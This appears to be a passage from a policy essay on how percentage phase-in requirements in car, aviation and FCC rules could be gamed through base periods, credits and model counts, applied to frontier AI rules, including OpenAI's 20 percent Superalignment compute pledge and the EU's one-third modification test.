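| In neither | 500,000 ÷ 1,200,000 | 42 percent |
| In the base only | 500,000 ÷ 1,500,000 | 33 percent |

Under NHTSA's method, the maker passes the 50 percent requirement although it has marked only a third of its vehicles. This makes sense if the device on line B prevents about as much theft as marking would, because the device then serves the rule's purpose. It would make much less sense if the company were exempt because compliance was too expensive. The drafter of a frontier AI rule with research or hardship exemptions would face the same choice and could easily overlook it.

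### Do multipliers reward early investment?

The usual argument for multipliers is that the first units of a new technology cost much more than later ones, and the company that makes them can't keep all the benefits. Competitors learn from its mistakes, and suppliers' prices fall for everyone. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore invest too little at the start. Counting each early unit twice gives the company a stronger reason to make it, and the regulator can withdraw the bonus as the technology matures, as the EU planned to do.

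But a multiplier also lets a company comply with fewer units, so it produces more early units only if companies would have missed the requirement without it, or if the regulator sets a higher percentage to compensate. Otherwise the benefit has to come from better units, which was the idea behind the air bag credit.

In Europe, the share of electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose from 3.5 percent in 2019 to 11.6 percent in 2020, the first year of the new super-credits. The European Commission (2022) attributed the rise to the stricter target and to national support measures. Because all of these changed at about the same time, the 2020 figures can't isolate the effect of double counting.

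The following year is a better test, because eight of the ten groups of makers had used up their super-credits in 2020, according to the next edition of ICCT's *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe*. Average emissions still fell by about 16 g/km in 2021, measured under a newer procedure that gives higher readings. All makers appeared to meet their targets, and only two groups needed any flexibilities to do so. Across the market, the flexibilities lowered the average by only 2 g/km.

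Many makers could probably have sold more electric cars in 2020 but didn't need to. A defender of super-credits could reply that the 2020 bonus gave makers the experience and factories they needed for 2021. This may be partly true, but makers couldn't have built much new capacity in response to one year's bonus, and they had known about the target for years and had good reason to prepare for it anyway.

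California provides the best evidence for the other side. Credits kept Tesla in profit in early 2013, when few other companies were selling long-range electric cars, and by 2024 Tesla had enough spare allowances to supply most of the British market. The credits seem to have supported the kind of early investor that a multiplier is meant to help. Their effect on battery swapping was much weaker. Two years after Tesla announced the technology, the state had only one swap station, although the bonus for a swap was worth more than the basic credits for the whole car.

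## Which period the base covers

A 50 percent requirement can mean very different amounts of work depending on which years the base covers. NHTSA often let carmakers choose either current production or that of earlier years as the base. The choice matters little when production grows by a few percent a year, but a great deal for a company whose volume triples.

A current-year base counts what the company produces this year. A past-average base uses the average of several earlier years, such as the previous three. A fixed historical base always uses the same earlier year or date. A cumulative base adds up everything since a starting point, as the US export rule of January 2026 does for AI chips. The table shows how much of this year's volume must comply under a 50 percent requirement.

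| Base | Flat volume | Growth of 5 percent a year | Tripling every year | Fivefold growth every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Average of the previous three years | 50 percent | 45 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| The year three years ago | 50 percent | 43 percent | 1.9 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Total of this year and the previous three, if no earlier units complied | Impossible | Impossible | 74 percent | 62 percent |

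For the tripling case, take a company that produces 100, 300 and 900 units in three years and 2,700 in the fourth. The average of the first three years is 433, and half of that is 217, or 8 percent of 2,700. In general, if volume grows by a factor g each year and the required share is r, the company must make this share of its current volume comply:

r(1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³)/3

Even a 100 percent requirement would cover only 433 of the 2,700 units, or 16 percent. The last step of a phase-in therefore must apply to current units, whatever base the earlier steps use. Including the current year in the three-year average, as one of NHTSA's air bag options did, raises the 8 percent to 24 percent.

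Using a past average raises the requirement for a shrinking company. If its volume falls by a fifth every year, half of its average over the previous three years is 79 percent of what it makes now. When a rule lets companies choose the base, growing companies will pick the past average and shrinking ones will pick current volume, so both will do less than 50 percent of the larger figure.

With a cumulative base, old non-compliant units still count against the company. A company that makes 100 units a year and has had three non-compliant years would need 200 compliant units in the fourth, twice its annual output. Growth helps because the newest year then makes up a larger share of the base.

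### The case for using earlier years

With a past-average base, a company knows its target on the first day of the year, whereas with a current-year base it can miss the target by accident if it sells more non-compliant units than it expected. A past-average base also prevents a company from raising this year's share by withholding units, although withholding them lowers the base for the next three years.

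However, padding becomes easier. Extra compliant units no longer enter the base, so at the 75 percent step a company needs to add only one for each unit of shortfall instead of four.

A shorter, more recent period would keep most of the predictability. If volume triples over a year, it grows by about 32 percent a quarter, so half of the previous quarter's volume is 38 percent of the current quarter's.

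Tripling each year is a realistic rate for at least one quantity in AI. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the historical growth of US computing power at about threefold a year. That figure covers the whole country, and a single developer may grow faster or slower. A developer's output of tokens can also grow faster than its computing capacity if it learns to produce more tokens per chip. The fivefold column in the table is only an illustration of such a case.

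### Credits, debts and the end of the year

Carry-forward credits cover a smaller share of later requirements when a company grows. Suppose a company makes 100 units in the first year of a schedule that requires 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent of units to comply, and all 100 do. It needed only 25, so it carries forward 75 credits. If volume stays flat, those credits cover the entire third-year requirement. If volume triples every year, the third-year requirement is 675 units and the credits cover 11 percent of it.

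This is true only if the regulator records credits in units. If the company could save 75 percentage points instead, it could skip the third year, and 75 compliant units would have replaced 675.

Compliant units borrowed from later years become very easy to repay. Suppose the company makes none in the first year and repays the missing 25 in the fourth, with the 3.5 percent annual interest that the UK charges carmakers. It would then owe about 28 units, or 1 percent of its volume that year. Because its volume triples every year, interest would have to be 200 percent a year to keep the debt at a constant share of volume.

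The weakest design combines credits with a base that averages past years. If half of the 2,700 units in the earlier example comply, the company has 1,350 compliant units and needs 217, so it earns 1,133 credits. The next year it makes 8,100 units. The requirement rises to 75 percent, but the average of the previous three years is 1,300, so the company needs 975 compliant units. Its credits cover all 975, so none of the 8,100 new units has to comply.

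Growth also makes it easier for a company to raise its percentage by delaying activity at the end of the year. A developer that has 20 compliant units out of 100 and needs 25 percent can postpone 20 non-compliant units until January, which leaves 20 out of 80. When volume triples steadily over a year, December accounts for about 13 percent of the annual total, compared with 8 percent when volume is flat, so the developer has more units it could postpone.

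As under the UK car mandate, the postponed units count in the next year, so at the 50 percent step the developer needs ten extra compliant units instead of five. But if its volume has tripled, ten units are a smaller share of its business than five were. Postponing may also be easier than it was for carmakers, because a developer can delay an internal training run until January without disappointing a customer.

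If a rule measures the percentage on a single day, such as December 31, a developer needs to meet it only on that day. It could rent compliant servers for the last week of December and return them in January.

### Two bases for noisy aircraft

US noise rules sort jet aircraft into stages, with Stage 3 aircraft quieter than Stage 2. In 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its operating rules to phase out Stage 2 aircraft weighing more than 75,000 pounds by 2000 (Federal Register, 2005).

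The phase-out had three interim dates. At each one, an airline could choose between two tests under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phased compliance for operators with base level*. It could reduce its Stage 2 aircraft to a percentage of its "base level", a historical count, or show that Stage 3 aircraft made up a minimum share of its current fleet. Angle of Attack, an aviation training company, gives the minimum shares in its copy of the rule. The last column applies the second test to an airline that starts with 60 Stage 2 and 40 Stage 3 aircraft.

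| After the end of | Stage 2 aircraft allowed, as a share of the base level | Minimum share of Stage 3 in the fleet | Stage 3 aircraft to add if the airline retires none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 75 percent | 55 percent | 34 |
| 1996 | 50 percent | 65 percent | 72 |
| 1998 | 25 percent | 75 percent | 140 |

If this airline's base level is also 60, it can pass in 1994 by retiring 15 Stage 2 aircraft. It can also pass by retiring none and adding 34 Stage 3 aircraft, so that 74 of its 134 aircraft, or 55.2 percent, are Stage 3. (Adding 33 would be enough, because the rule rounds fractions in favour of keeping one more Stage 2 aircraft.) Replacing 15 Stage 2 aircraft with Stage 3 ones would pass both tests.

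Retiring 15 aircraft removes a quarter of the noisiest planes, while adding 34 leaves all of them flying and increases traffic, so people near the airport would notice the difference.

The fleet test was still a sensible option. An airline that had bought quiet aircraft early might have had only a few Stage 2 aircraft left, and the base level test alone would have forced it to give up a quarter of them. Under the fleet test, an airline that already had 55 percent Stage 3 aircraft could meet the first deadline without changing its fleet. An airline with a very old fleet would more likely choose the base level test.

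Adding 34 airliners just to raise the compliant share would also be far too expensive, so growth made sense only for airlines that wanted the aircraft anyway. AI companies are in a different position. Suppose a developer has 60 non-compliant servers and 40 compliant ones and triples its total to 300 within a year. If all the new servers comply, 80 percent of the total is compliant, which meets the 75 percent step while the 60 old servers keep running.

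The base level test would be much stricter for this developer. It limits non-compliant units to a share of an old count, so a 75 percent limit would allow only 45 of the old servers no matter how many new ones the developer bought.

The FAA also had to decide who held the base level. eCFR's *Base level*, the current official text, starts from the Stage 2 aircraft that an airline owned or leased and had listed in its operating documents. Airlines could transfer base level to each other along with aircraft, and each airline's limit depended on the base level it held on the compliance date.

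Airlines could try to exploit this by swapping aircraft. An airline with a base level of 60 and 48 Stage 2 aircraft at the end of 1994 would be three over its limit of 45. Four more units of base level would raise the limit to 48, and the airline might try to get them by exchanging equal numbers of Stage 2 aircraft with a competitor that had base level to spare. The Code of Federal Regulations did not let companies use a transaction to establish compliance if it left both with as many Stage 2 aircraft as before.

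New airlines had no history to measure, so they had a separate schedule. Angle of Attack's *Phased Compliance for New Entrants* lists its requirements, which were that 25, 50 and 75 percent of an airline's current fleet be Stage 3 at the same three dates. The two schedules were roughly consistent, because an established airline with only Stage 2 aircraft would reach the same shares by replacing them one for one under the base level test.

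The final deadline applied to every remaining aircraft, which limited how long an airline could rely on growth. According to Angle of Attack's *Waivers From Final Compliance*, an airline could apply for a waiver to get more time if at least 85 percent of the aircraft it used in the contiguous United States would meet the Stage 3 limits by July 1999. It also needed a plan, with firm orders, for replacing or modifying the rest.

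By 2005 the FAA was describing the phase-out as something it had carried out. That doesn't show how many airlines chose each test, or whether any of them met the interim deadlines mainly by growing.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known percentage promise in AI safety used a fixed historical base, which many people seem to have missed. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. The pledge was voluntary and had no rising steps, so it was not a phase-in, but it shows how a percentage of a fixed base becomes a smaller share of a company's total compute as that total grows.

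If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and tripled it every year, the promised 20 units would be 6.7 percent of the total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and about 0.25 percent after four. To provide 20 percent of its capacity as measured after two years, OpenAI would have needed 180 units. The growth rate here is an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's actual growth.

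"Secured" is also vague, because it could mean chips already running or capacity that OpenAI had only contracted for, which can be much larger. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* lists later agreements to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments in 2025 at $600 billion. These figures measure money and electricity rather than operations, so they don't give a growth rate for compute, but they suggest that the 2023 base soon became small next to OpenAI's plans.

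OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20 percent, even of the July 2023 amount. They said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and that its budget came out of the company's ordinary quarterly allocation.

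One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Even if it meant 20 percent in each year, OpenAI would have owed 20 units for four years, or 80 unit-years. Under the tripling assumption, it would have had at least 2,700 units throughout the fourth year, so it could have waited until then and delivered everything with no more than 3 percent of its capacity.

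Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But the basic complaint is credible because Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five senators then asked OpenAI about the pledge, and the wording began to change:

| Statement | Share of what | For what | Over what time |
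|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| The senators' question, 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Sam Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

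The US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) restated the commitment without its fixed base. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In his letter, he kept the base but said the commitment had never been meant for one team alone. Altman, the chief executive, dropped the word "secured" in the post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduced, so a reader could easily take his version to mean 20 percent of everything OpenAI now had.

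Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI's original announcement called Superalignment its main bet but expected many teams to contribute. Broadening the pledge from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general is harder to defend. The announcement described the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on making its current models safer. Counting all safety work would let OpenAI count some of that existing work toward the pledge.

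OpenAI has not necessarily broken the literal promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and the wording allows the company to leave most of the compute until then. To check, outsiders would need to know the size of the 2023 base and how much compute has gone to alignment since. The case that OpenAI failed the team it announced is much stronger than the case that it missed a target.

In August 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar number for the company's new monitoring. Overhead is normally a percentage of the work it is added to. On that reading, 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work would be 16.7 percent of the total of 120. Monitoring is also not alignment research, so it would not count towards the 2023 pledge as OpenAI first worded it, although it could count as one of Altman's "safety efforts".

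## Counting models

A requirement that half of a company's models comply gives a model with a thousand buyers the same weight as one with a million. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phones and broadcasting in the United States, has counted models in rules that make mobile phones usable with hearing aids and let parents block television programmes. It counted individual television sets in a rule that helped broadcasters move from analogue to digital signals. These are product mandates, and only loosely comparable to safety rules, but the FCC had to decide what to count in each, as regulators would in a percentage rule for AI models.

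### Phones that work with hearing aids

In 2003 the FCC decided that 50 percent of the digital phone models each manufacturer or carrier offered must meet stricter limits on radio interference by February 2008. Two years later it confirmed that the requirement applied separately to each air interface, the radio technology that connects a phone to its network. Otherwise a company with ten models for one kind of network and ten for another could have complied by making all of the first group meet the limits and none of the second.

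The 2003 order only encouraged companies to include a cheap model and an advanced one among their compatible phones. In 2008 the FCC added a requirement for a variety of features and a "refresh" rule, under which manufacturers had to renew a certain percentage of their compatible models every year, according to the FCC. Without a rule like this, a company could meet a percentage based on a plain count of models by keeping outdated phones in its catalogue.

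The required share then rose in steps, until the FCC's *Achieving 100% Wireless Handset Model Hearing Aid Compatibility* (2024) extended it to every model.

| Required share of models | Manufacturers | Nationwide carriers | Other carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 percent | October 2018 | April 2019 | April 2020 |
| 85 percent | October 2021 | April 2022 | April 2023 |
| 100 percent | After a 24-month transition | After 30 months | After 42 months |

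Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer mostly decides which handsets count as distinct models, as long as its designations are consistent with its own marketing practices. But different model numbers don't create different models if they only separate phones sold to different carriers, or mark some other distinction unrelated to form, features or capabilities. So a company can't turn one compatible phone into four by giving each carrier its own number, but it could probably do so by giving each version a different camera.

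The 2024 order applies a similar test to updates. A company that recertifies a phone under a newer standard can keep the old model number unless it physically altered the phone's form, features or capabilities to meet that standard.

As NHTSA did for Porsche, the FCC made an exception for companies with small product ranges, generally those offering no more than two models for an air interface. The FCC is now removing the exception in three steps, which makes sense because a small range is no particular disadvantage when 100 percent of models must comply.

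None of these percentages is weighted by sales. Suppose a manufacturer offers 20 models, 16 of them compatible, when the requirement is 85 percent. It could make one more model compatible, or it could drop two incompatible ones and have 16 out of 18, which is 89 percent. If it drops the two incompatible models that sell worst, hardly any customer will end up with a different phone.

The FCC had a fairly good reason to ignore sales. It wanted people with hearing loss to have the same choice of phones as everyone else, and that choice depends on how many models are compatible, not on how many people buy them. Few companies seem to have needed to manipulate the count. About 93 percent of manufacturers' models were compatible by August 2022, and the FCC found that most companies had reached 100 percent before that level became compulsory.

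The 100 percent rule still includes a partial requirement. Every phone model must work with hearing aids through sound, but only 85 percent of models must also work through a telecoil, a small coil in the hearing aid that picks up a magnetic signal from the phone. The other 15 percent must offer Bluetooth instead. The manufacturer can choose which models go in which group, again regardless of sales.

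### Half of all television models

The V-chip blocks television programmes according to their ratings. The FCC first proposed that manufacturers include it in half of their models with screens of at least 13 inches by July 1998, and in the rest a year later. Manufacturers objected that designing a television takes 18 to 24 months. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) moved the two dates to July 1999 and January 2000. Counting models made sense for easing this burden, because a manufacturer designs each model once, no matter how many sets it sells.

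*Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required manufacturers to include the V-chip in "one-half of their product models". It doesn't define a model, mention sales or make any provision for manufacturers with few models. A manufacturer with ten models could therefore comply by putting the V-chip in its five least popular ones, even if those made up only 10 percent of its sales.

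The trade press article *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*, from Next TV, described the requirement differently, as covering half of all new televisions. Most parents would probably have assumed the same.

The FCC's order and the official summary in the Federal Register (1998) also differ from the rule itself on older designs. They refer to "new product models", but the rule leaves out "new". A 1998 design still in production in August 1999 belongs in the base under the rule, but arguably not under the order. The difference mattered little, since every covered set needed the V-chip six months later.

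The FCC was more careful about which products counted in the base. It refused Philips's request to exempt televisions for hotels, hospitals and schools, because the law exempted only small screens. It excluded tuner boards sold separately for computers. A tuner and a monitor counted as a covered television if they shared a case or were sold together, so a company could avoid the rule by selling them separately. The FCC recognised this risk and promised to revisit the rule if necessary.

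### Half of the sets shipped

The digital tuner mandate counted units. Older televisions could not receive the digital signals that broadcasters were moving to, so the FCC required tuners in new sets, beginning with the most expensive. The FCC's *Requirements for Digital Television Receiving Capability* (2005) gives the schedule, which applied to the sets that each company imported or shipped:

| Screen size | Half of units | All units |
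|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and above | July 2004 | July 2005 |
| 25 to 36 inches | July 2005 | July 2006, later moved to March 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | No intermediate step | July 2007 |

A company couldn't comply by putting tuners only in models that nobody bought. But this caused a new problem, because manufacturers decide what to design but not what retailers order, and the FCC had no rule about what retailers could stock.

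TV Technology's *Tuner Mandate Loses Steam in the Real World* compared two versions of a 50-inch Hitachi television, which cost $2,999.97 without a digital tuner and $3,299.97 with one. The extra $300 typically also paid for a cable card slot. Panasonic, Philips and Sharp told the FCC that retailers had ordered the cheaper sets partly because they expected them to become scarce. Most customers also had cable or satellite television and saw no need for the tuner.

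In the first months of the rule, an average of only 21 of the 86 large sets in a sample of advertisements, or about 24 percent, had digital tuners. The sample counts advertisements rather than sales or shipments, and retailers may have advertised their cheapest sets. The figure fits the manufacturers' account of what retailers wanted, but it does not show that any manufacturer missed the 50 percent requirement.

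Trade groups for the manufacturers and retailers asked the FCC to drop the 50 percent step for mid-size sets and to require tuners in all of them from March 2006 instead of July. Once every set had a tuner, customers could no longer choose a cheaper set without one. Broadcasters objected that there would then be no requirement for eight months, including Christmas and the Super Bowl.

The FCC took the earlier final date and kept the 50 percent step. In the Federal Register it conceded that the partial requirement might have confused the market, but expected that significantly fewer sets would have tuners without it. This seems right, because the retailers' group had itself argued that demand for sets with tuners existed but fell short of half the market, which implies that a 50 percent rule would raise the number. The FCC cited no shipment figures for large sets, though, so it could not say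 how well the requirement had worked in its first year.

Manufacturers could also reduce the base, much as carmakers could by disabling event data recorders. The mandate applied only to televisions with an analogue tuner, so removing that tuner took a non-compliant set out of the count, and customers with cable boxes might never notice. The FCC said it did not set a date even earlier than March 2006 partly because manufacturers that couldn't meet it might switch to screens without tuners.

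### When is an AI model a separate model?

AI developers can change their products much more cheaply than phone manufacturers can. A developer may update a model several times under one name. It may fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, and sell separate variants for law and programming. It may distil a model by training a smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers. A routed system sends each request to one of several models, although the customer sees a single product.

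A rule could count models by product name, set of weights or pre-training run. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The table shows how many models each method would give.

| What the developer offers | Product names | Sets of weights | Pre-training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model and two later updates under the same name | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Three fine-tuned variants of one model, each with its own name | 3 | 3 | 1 |
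| A large model and a small one distilled from it, with its own pre-training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One product that routes requests to three separately trained models | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The definition used for phones would be a poor choice for AI models. It relies on the company's marketing unless two versions have the same form, features and capabilities, so a developer could count a law variant and a programming variant as separate models because their capabilities differ. Counting sets of weights is more precise but gives the developer even more control over the total, because every small round of training produces a new set. Pre-training runs are the hardest of the three to multiply, since each can be very expensive.

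One pre-training run can produce both safe and unsafe variants. If a developer fixes nine of the ten variants in such a family, the rule has to specify whether the family complies. NHTSA faced a similar choice in its anti-theft rules and required carmakers to mark every vehicle in any line they wanted to count toward the required percentage. The equivalent for AI would be to count a family as compliant only if all its variants are. This might discourage a developer from fixing any variant until it could fix them all.

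It is also hard to decide whether to count unreleased models. The phone rules cover only models that a company offers for sale or use, and a prototype in a laboratory doesn't harm shoppers. But an unreleased AI model can be dangerous, since someone could steal it or the developer could use it to write much of its own software. If the denominator includes only released models, a developer can keep a non-compliant model out of it by using that model only internally. If it includes all models, the developer can add small compliant ones that no customer ever sees. Requiring every internal model above a certain size to comply, separately from the percentage requirement, would avoid both problems.

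### The one-third test

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that partly clarify what counts as a separate model under the EU's AI Act. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, including updates and fine-tuning, counts as work on the same model.

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

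Take an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so that one third is 2 × 10^25:

| Computation used for the modification | Share of the original | New model? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 percent | No |
| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 percent | No |
| 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 percent | Yes |

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the company modifying a model doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification in the middle row would then produce a new model, but not if the original developer had published its figure. One company's secrecy can therefore change another company's legal position, and if a percentage rule used this test, the number of models counted would depend on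 what developers disclosed.

The Commission wrote the test to decide who has duties under the act, and it suits that purpose. Most businesses that fine-tune a large model use far less than a third of the computation used to train the original, and few of them could produce a full set of safety documents for it. If a phase-in used the test to count models, it would also prevent the cheapest way of padding the count, because a developer couldn't release 20 lightly fine-tuned copies of a compliant model and count them as 20 models.

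The one-third test has gaps, however. A company could modify a model three times, using 30 percent of the original computation each time. The changes would total 90 percent, but none would count as a new model if each were tested separately. The test is also relative to the original, so making a new model from a small one takes little computation. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the modification needs only slightly more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American frontier threshold. A percentage rule would therefore also need a minimum model size.

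More seriously, computation is a poor measure of how much safer or more dangerous a model has become. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below one third, can remove a model's safeguards. If the rule treated the result as the same model, the version without safeguards would keep the original's compliant status. The FRONTIER Act's safety reports cover each "substantially modified" model, which leaves more room to consider a change's effects but makes developers less certain which changes count.

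### How many models a rule would cover

A percentage of models also depends on how many models exceed the legal threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated this number in April 2025. They projected the total computation available for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their median case, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models. They then divided the training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

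The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, while the last counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
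| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within their intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is stronger support. It gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and a separate count found 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model using its recorded value.

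Their totals differ from the number of models that any law will cover. The database they used includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models will never be available in the EU or the United States, and the EU's rules may not apply to image and video generators. The totals also exclude modified versions made by other companies. If regulators counted those, the base could be much larger and would depend heavily on something like the one-third test.

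A fixed threshold makes padding easier over time. In the median forecast, three models exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. A developer of one of these models could train a compliant model just above 10^26 FLOP with about 1 percent of the computation, and the two models would count equally.

Kumar and Manning's alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If the rule covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest, each model added to the count would need at least a tenth of the largest run's computation. The number of new models covered each year would also stay fairly steady, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. But they point out that the choice depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

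A moving threshold can change the base. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and the rule covers one developer's non-compliant model at 2 × 10^26. When a competitor trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the non-compliant model drops out of the base, although nobody has made it safer and its customers still use it. Kumar and Manning's illustration avoids this by classifying models as developers train them, based on the largest model that existed at the start of a three-month period. Each model would then have to keep its classification for as long as anyone used it.

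### Changing the share without changing the use

The whole industry releases only about 15 new models near the frontier each year, so small changes to a developer's list would matter a great deal. For example, a developer might have three models under a rule that counts models by product name. Model A handles 50 percent of the developer's customer requests, B handles 30 percent and C handles 20 percent, and only C complies.

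| Move | Compliant models | Share of models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| Split C into three named variants | 3 of 5 | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| Merge A and B into one routed product | 1 of 2 | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Retire B and send its customers to A | 1 of 2 | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Split C and merge A and B | 3 of 4 | 75 percent | 20 percent |

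In every row, non-compliant models still answer 80 percent of requests, yet the developer can pass the first three steps of a typical phase-in just by rearranging its products. The earlier example of four models had a similar mismatch between models and computation, but it came from the developer's actual product range and was not created by rearranging products.

Counting pre-training runs would stop the first move, because C's variants share one run. It would also stop the second, because A and B come from different runs. It would not stop the developer from retiring B. That move is also the hardest to object to, because companies routinely retire old models, and if B was more dangerous than A, retiring it makes everyone safer. A regulator could keep retired models in the base until the end of the year, but a developer that planned ahead would retire B in December.

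Weighting the models by use would fix the problem shown in the table, but it would give a rarely used model almost no weight. That would be a mistake for risks like theft or loss of control, which depend little on use. For these risks, counting models makes more sense than it appears to from the table, although a count still gives the most and least capable models equal weight.

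## Counting compute

Splitting one AI model into three named variants doesn't change how much computation they use, which is a good reason to count compute instead of models. But a rule would have to specify what to measure. It could count operations for training, inference or both. It could instead use installed capacity (what a company's chips could do at full speed), chip-hours (how long the chips actually ran) or the company's spending on chips.

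Suppose a developer subject to the earlier hypothetical rule on tamper-resistant servers has 6,000 chips on compliant servers and 4,000 identical chips on older, non-compliant ones. The compliant chips are busy 40 percent of the time. They only answer requests, and they use an 8-bit number format that doubles the operations they do per hour. The other chips are busy 90 percent of the time, use a 16-bit format, and spend three quarters of their working hours on training. The developer owns the compliant chips, which cost it $60 million a year, and rents the others for $140 million a year.

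In the table, one unit of operations is what a busy chip does in an hour in the 16-bit format.

| Base | Compliant | Non-compliant | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60 percent |
| Chip-hours worked in an average hour | 2,400 | 3,600 | 40 percent |
| Training operations per hour | 0 | 2,700 | 0 percent |
| Inference operations per hour | 4,800 | 900 | 84 percent |
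| All operations per hour | 4,800 | 3,600 | 57 percent |
| Yearly spending | $60 million | $140 million | 30 percent |

The developer would pass a 50 percent requirement on three of the six measures. It would pass on total operations only because of the number format. If the compliant chips also used 16 bits, their share would drop from 57 to 40 percent.

The developer could easily manipulate each base in a different way. It could raise its share of chip-hours by running pointless jobs on the compliant servers, or its share of spending by overpaying a sister company for secure ones. Installed capacity is probably the best base for a server rule, since an inspector can count the chips and the developer can't change the total quickly. Its weakness is that idle chips count as much as busy ones.

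The rules need to specify whose base includes rented chips. If chips count toward their owner's base, this developer's share is 100 percent, because the 4,000 non-compliant chips fall in the cloud company's base. A developer that relies heavily on rented capacity, as OpenAI does, would have only a small base. If chips count toward their user's base, the cloud company can leave out every chip its customers use. Counting rented chips in both bases would prevent either company from leaving them out, but each chip would then appear in two totals.

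### Total processing performance

A plain count of chips would treat an old chip like a new one. US export controls therefore weight each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The last term, b, is the length of the numbers in bits.

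Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. This figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, uses the same value to define its unit of computing capacity.

The factor of two is easy to get wrong. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of export controls, describes a chip's 330.3 trillion operations a second as MacTOPS and multiplies by 16 to get 5,284.8. This result is correct for a figure in operations, but if the figure were in MacTOPS, the formula would give twice as much. Two companies that made this mistake in opposite directions would report totals for the same chips that differed by a factor of four.

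Multiplying by the number of bits mostly removes the effect of number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, but each involves half as many bits, so the TPP hardly changes. When formats give different values, the highest one counts. A chip that manages 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits has a TPP of 24,000, even if its owner only uses it at 16 bits, where the value would be 16,000. TPP excludes the higher speeds advertised for sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data.

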